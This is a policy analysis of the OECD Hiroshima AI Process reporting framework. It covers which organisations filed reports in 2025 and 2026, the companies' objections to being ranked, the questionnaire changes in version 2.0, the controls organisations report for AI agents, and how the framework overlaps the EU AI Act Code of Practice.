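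The finding that fewer than half of the 17 task force members filed reports needs qualification. Seven of the 17 names match reports from 2025 if Amazon's report counts for Amazon Web Services, and Google's report could cover Google DeepMind as an eighth. Three of the remaining nine (DFKI, LNE and SaferAI) are not companies and were never likely to report as companies do. The other six are Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenText. Meta and Mistral AI are the most important of these because both develop large models that other organisations build on.

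The study has ties to companies it assessed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted donations to Brookings, and one author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Its criticism of large developers' reports suggests that these ties did not soften its findings much.

### The dispute over ranking

Ema and colleagues gathered the fullest account of the companies' side. In April and May 2025 they interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations, for about 30 to 45 minutes per company. Seven were the Japanese companies that had pledged at the launch to report, and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The interviewees spoke anonymously and as individuals, which probably made them franker. All 11 companies are large, as the researchers did not manage to interview anyone from the smaller organisations.

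Some interviewees took part to show international bodies that they followed emerging norms, while others hoped to influence legislation at home. Companies that sell to businesses wrote for their clients' engineers and compliance staff, and others wrote for the general public. Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation name its main audience at the start of its report. This would take almost no effort and would at least help readers see when two reports had different purposes.

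Many interviewees also said the reporting helped their company internally, because several departments had to work together to answer the questions. Participants similarly told the OECD that the work had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. These accounts are believable, partly because some Japanese interviewees described the same coordination as a significant burden. But some companies mainly rearranged information they had already published, and they presumably learned less. A confidential questionnaire could also provide this benefit, so it is a stronger reason to fill in the form than to publish the answers.

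The sharpest disagreement came at a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, where most of the interviewees met government officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly when Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating reports and a sample ranking. In slides from July, the Ema Lab, The University of Tokyo (2025) recorded that many companies opposed any ranking that ignored differences between business models. The OECD also reported the objection that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part.

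The point about honesty is a good one, because KDDI would lose marks for admitting that it offers no rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, while a company that wrote vaguely about "engaging with the security community" might not. As long as nobody checks the answers, a ranking would measure how well companies write about safety. The argument about business models is also fair, since a telephone company and a developer of frontier models face different risks, but it would not rule out comparing Google with OpenAI.

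Still, the objections come from those who would be ranked, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may resist comparison when it would expose gaps. They also point out that careful companies get little credit for better practices if outsiders can't see the difference. The OECD had promised comparability when it launched the framework, and customers need some of it to choose a supplier. Publishing plain facts side by side, such as how often each company reviews its security or whether outsiders test its models, would help customers without anyone scoring the companies.

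Neither group of researchers asks the OECD to audit companies. Ema and colleagues would leave audits to mechanisms outside the framework, so that it remains a way to give companies credit for openness. Bogen and colleagues want each report to state which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what result. That would keep the form voluntary and let readers discount claims that nobody had examined, although a company could still choose a friendly auditor or submit only its strongest practices for review.

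Businesses argue for keeping the reports voluntary mostly on the grounds that this is convenient and can cover more companies. In the OECD's press release, Amanda Craig of Microsoft said the framework could streamline reporting and help organisations agree on what to disclose. Jerry Sheehan, an OECD director, said voluntary reporting could reduce the fragmentation of rules between countries. Some of Ema and colleagues' interviewees hoped that a single report might one day satisfy several national laws. A voluntary form can also cover companies in countries that have no such laws, and small firms might give up on a more demanding form.

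The first year supports only part of this case. Very different kinds of organisations reported, including some that were unlikely targets for regulation, but Meta and Mistral AI did not, with no obvious consequences. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could consider the reports when buying AI systems or awarding funding. That would give absent companies a reason to report, but it would also give every company a stronger reason to exaggerate.

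## The revised framework and the reports of 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7 digital ministers. Before the launch, it tried out the new form with organisations from seven countries, and a notice on its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page was still inviting volunteers in March. The OECD (2026) doesn't give the number of participants or describe their comments in its launch announcement, so it's hard to tell what the trial changed. But most of the revisions match complaints that organisations made in the 2024 pilot or after the first round of reports.

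### What the OECD changed

Respondents now start by ticking one or more roles. Model developers build and train models, application developers build products around them, and deployers put those products to use. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* marks each of its 31 numbered questions with symbols for the intended roles. Model developers and application developers each have 30 recommended questions, while deployers have 22. For example, a deployer can skip the question about the sources of training data.

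This addresses the confusion in the first round about which role to write from. But a company that selects all three roles still gives a single set of answers and has no field for naming the systems those answers describe.

The OECD also turned many open questions into lists of tick boxes, usually followed by space for a description. Three subjects show what the new format gains and loses:

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
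|---|---|---|
| Classifying risks | One open question on how the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | Tick boxes for methods, such as an internal taxonomy; then an open question on the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" |
| Rewards for reporting problems | The last of three questions that share one text box | A separate question with tick boxes for paid rewards and six other incentives; then space for links and details |
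| Security reviews | An open question on how often the organisation reviews its security measures | A tick box for reviewing them "regularly" |

The first change partly meets the pilot participants' request for an explanation of "unreasonable risks". Each organisation still sets its own definition, but the OECD now suggests basing it either on what a model can do or on how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be. It also asks who decides whether to deploy a system and what evidence they need. If two developers disagreed about how much help with a pathogen is acceptable, their answers would now reveal the difference unless they were fairly evasive. The tick boxes also include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy, none of which appeared in version 1.0.

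The revised question about rewards is a clear improvement. In 2025, a company that didn't mention rewards might have offered none or might have overlooked the question, which came at the end of a crowded box. The revised framework includes "paid rewards" in a list of options, and leaving it unticked is much stronger evidence that a company doesn't offer them.

The third change is a step backwards, because the old question could produce precise answers. KDDI, for example, answered that it reviewed its security at least once a year. Now a company that reviews its security every month can tick the same box as one that reviews it every three years. The OECD asks elsewhere how often organisations review their risk management practices in general, so some may still mention security there.

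The OECD has also added examples to most of the open questions, as pilot participants had requested, but it still sets no word limits. Participants had also asked for a better fit with other voluntary schemes, so organisations can now tick the names of several standards and codes they follow. However, aligning the framework with other schemes also added work. It brought in a new question on publishing statistics about how people use AI and a tick box on testing in under-represented languages, both taken from voluntary commitments that companies made in New Delhi.

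The most common request in the pilot was for less repetition, and version 2.0 only partly meets it. The OECD merged two nearly identical questions about safety research, but it still asks about technical standards in both Section 1 and Section 4, with overlapping lists of options. The drop from 39 numbered questions to 31 is also misleading, because version 2.0 has another 43 lettered questions beneath them. Many of these need only a few ticks, or apply only after a "yes". Still, the OECD's trial page, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, gave an estimated completion time of three to four hours, the same as for version 1.0.

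The OECD particularly wanted to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized firms. The tick boxes and the shorter list for deployers should help them. Respondents can also save their work and finish later, whereas pilot participants had to finish in one session. Most questions also have a field for naming tools or metrics, linked to the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Organisations can propose additions to the catalogue. If organisations fill in these fields, readers can look up the testing tools they name instead of relying on a general statement that a company tests thoroughly.

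Some suggestions from the first round had no visible effect. Version 2.0 has no field for independent audits, which Bogen and colleagues had proposed in the Brookings study, or for the report's main audience, which Ema and colleagues had wanted. The OECD asks whether an organisation's public documents summarise the results of safety tests, and where to find them, but it doesn't ask for the results.

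The questionnaire also no longer contains the word "bias", although the code lists bias among the risks developers should test for. The OECD refers instead to "fairness" and to different outcomes across groups of users. Companies can still describe their work on discrimination under those headings, but those that have done little can avoid the subject more easily.

### Who reported in 2026

At the launch, the OECD said that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete a report. It received 31 reports between June and September and published them all on 2 October. Another four followed in November, from By My Side Labs in South Korea, SUHUL in the United States, Cognisant in Japan and Odysai in France.

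Pledges were a poor guide to who would report. The OECD's announcement names at least 55 organisations, of which 20 had a new report on the OECD's list by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Mistral AI were among those that did not. At least ten of the 31 organisations in the October batch, including Anthropic, were not named in the announcement.

Google very probably reported too. The list names no organisation for one American report published on 2 October, or for an American entry from 18 April 2025, the date of Google's 2025 report. If the October report is Google's, all the largest American developers from the first round except Amazon have reported again. Meta had neither pledged nor reported.

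| Country | Reports published on 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | 9 |
| Japan | 7 |
| United States | 6 |
| Canada | 4 |
| Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania, South Korea | 1 each |
| Total | 31 |

Nine French organisations reported in 2026, up from none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, which probably explains much of the increase. The nine include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. The United Kingdom and Italy still had no reports after two rounds.

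Assuming the unnamed report is Google's, 16 of the 31 organisations were reporting for a second time and 15 were new. The new ones include the Canadian developer Cohere and OpenText, a member of the original task force. Nine of the 25 organisations from 2025 had not filed again, although TELUS's new report may also cover its subsidiary TELUS Digital. By the end of November, each of the nine had gone more than a year without reporting. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* allows the OECD to remove such organisations from the HAIP brand page, as version 1.0 did. The OECD still publishes their old reports, so readers can compare what a company reported in different years.

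The OECD has extended the deadline for late reports to be included in its next analysis. The original cut-off was 1 September 2026, but the analysis will now cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027, according to *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD staff blog post from November.

### What organisations reported about AI agents

Version 1.0 had no questions about AI agents, which the OECD defines as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach a goal. An agent might read a customer's email, look up the order and issue a refund without a person approving each step. Its mistakes can therefore do damage before anyone notices, and the damage depends heavily on what the agent has access to.

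Version 2.0 covers agents in several places. The main question is whether the organisation develops or deploys "agentic AI systems". Organisations that do must tick the controls they apply, such as limits on what an agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and logs of the agent's actions. Those with no controls can tick "Not currently implemented".

In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a blog post of 1 December, staff members Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi gave the first results from the 31 reports:

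- 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents.
- 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
- 16 of the 26 describe how they cover agents when they manage risk over a system's life.
- 8 of the 26 describe assessing the whole system around the model, including its tools, data, memory and connections to other systems.

The first number depends on what respondents count as an agent. The question covers any system that can "autonomously plan/act or use tools", which could include a chatbot that searches the web. But in a note on the same form, "agentic AI" means only systems made up of several coordinated agents. Russo and Choi found that organisations' use ranged from a handful of internal research agents to features across thousands of product releases, so the 26 organisations face very different risks.

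The last number is the most interesting, because assessing only the model would miss problems that depend on how it is used. A model may behave well in tests and still cause serious trouble once a company connects it to its payroll system, where the tests never covered what it could do. Companies do not need a large safety team to make the wider assessment. One firm with fewer than ten employees reported that it checks which tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

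Some of the other 18 may also consider the system around the model without having mentioned it. The eight described this wider approach in their own words, whereas the figure of 20 probably comes from a tick box, since version 2.0 has one for identifying the risks of agents. The six organisations that use agents but reported no specific way of identifying their risks are harder to excuse, because ticking a box takes little effort, though they may rely on general procedures that also cover agents.

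### What a tick measures

The OECD still doesn't verify the answers, so the share of organisations that tick a box measures how many are willing to state publicly, under their own names, that they do something matching the description. These statements have some value because a customer can ask a supplier to prove the claim and a former employee can contradict it. But the share doesn't show how often an organisation follows the practice, in which products, or whether it works. A company that records every action of every agent and one that keeps logs for a single trial product both count as "logging". The 31 organisations also volunteered, so 26 of 31 is weak evidence of how common agents are among companies in general.

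Research on company annual reports suggests that companies often mention a risk without describing it in any detail. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the United Kingdom. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained a disclosure that Jaworski classed as substantive. The rise in mentions therefore overstates how much more open companies became about AI. The exact numbers are uncertain because the models' labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers.

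The comparison is imperfect because the companies in Jaworski's sample chose whether to mention AI, while the OECD gives its respondents a list of good practices. That probably makes overclaiming easier in the OECD's reports. But version 2.0 usually has a text box near the tick boxes, so the OECD could run a similar test in its next analysis. For each practice, it could publish the number of organisations that ticked the box and the number that also gave a specific description. Without the second number, a reader who counts ticks will give the highest rank to the organisations that tick boxes most freely.

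### The EU's binding rules

The EU supplements its AI Act with a Code of Practice that sets out one way for companies that provide general-purpose models to meet some of the Act's duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way.

Businesses still hope to satisfy several authorities with one set of answers. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce described fragmented regulation as a main hurdle to responsible use of AI. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0 of the framework, and it has an interest in simpler rules because it sells AI agents internationally.

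In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, give the best estimate of the overlap. They report that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that the AI Act or the EU code also covers, and that 58% of these have "strong or partial alignment". About 46% of all the questions therefore align at least partly, though a company may still have much to add where the match is partial.

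A company that has documented how it governs risk under the EU code can reuse much of that material for version 2.0 of the framework, where the OECD asks which bodies are involved, which of them make decisions and who is finally accountable. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks of the most capable models: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

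An answer written for the OECD works much less well under the EU code. A company could truthfully tick "Senior management oversight" and explain that one executive decides everything, and the OECD would publish that answer. The same arrangement would fall short of the EU code because nobody would be providing assurance.

Confidentiality also limits how far one text can serve both purposes. Providers that sign the EU code give the Commission safety documents that include details they would not want competitors or attackers to see. A company can draw on the same evidence for its OECD report, but because that report is public, it would have to remove those details. The public version would then contain too little information for a regulator.

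This part of the EU code matters little to most of the 31 organisations, since a transport operator or a school is unlikely to train a model that poses systemic risks. They may have other duties under the AI Act as deployers or as providers of particular products. The OECD states that taking part in its framework does not amount to compliance with any other framework. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and fine it for breaking the law, while the OECD can at most remove an organisation from its list for a false report.
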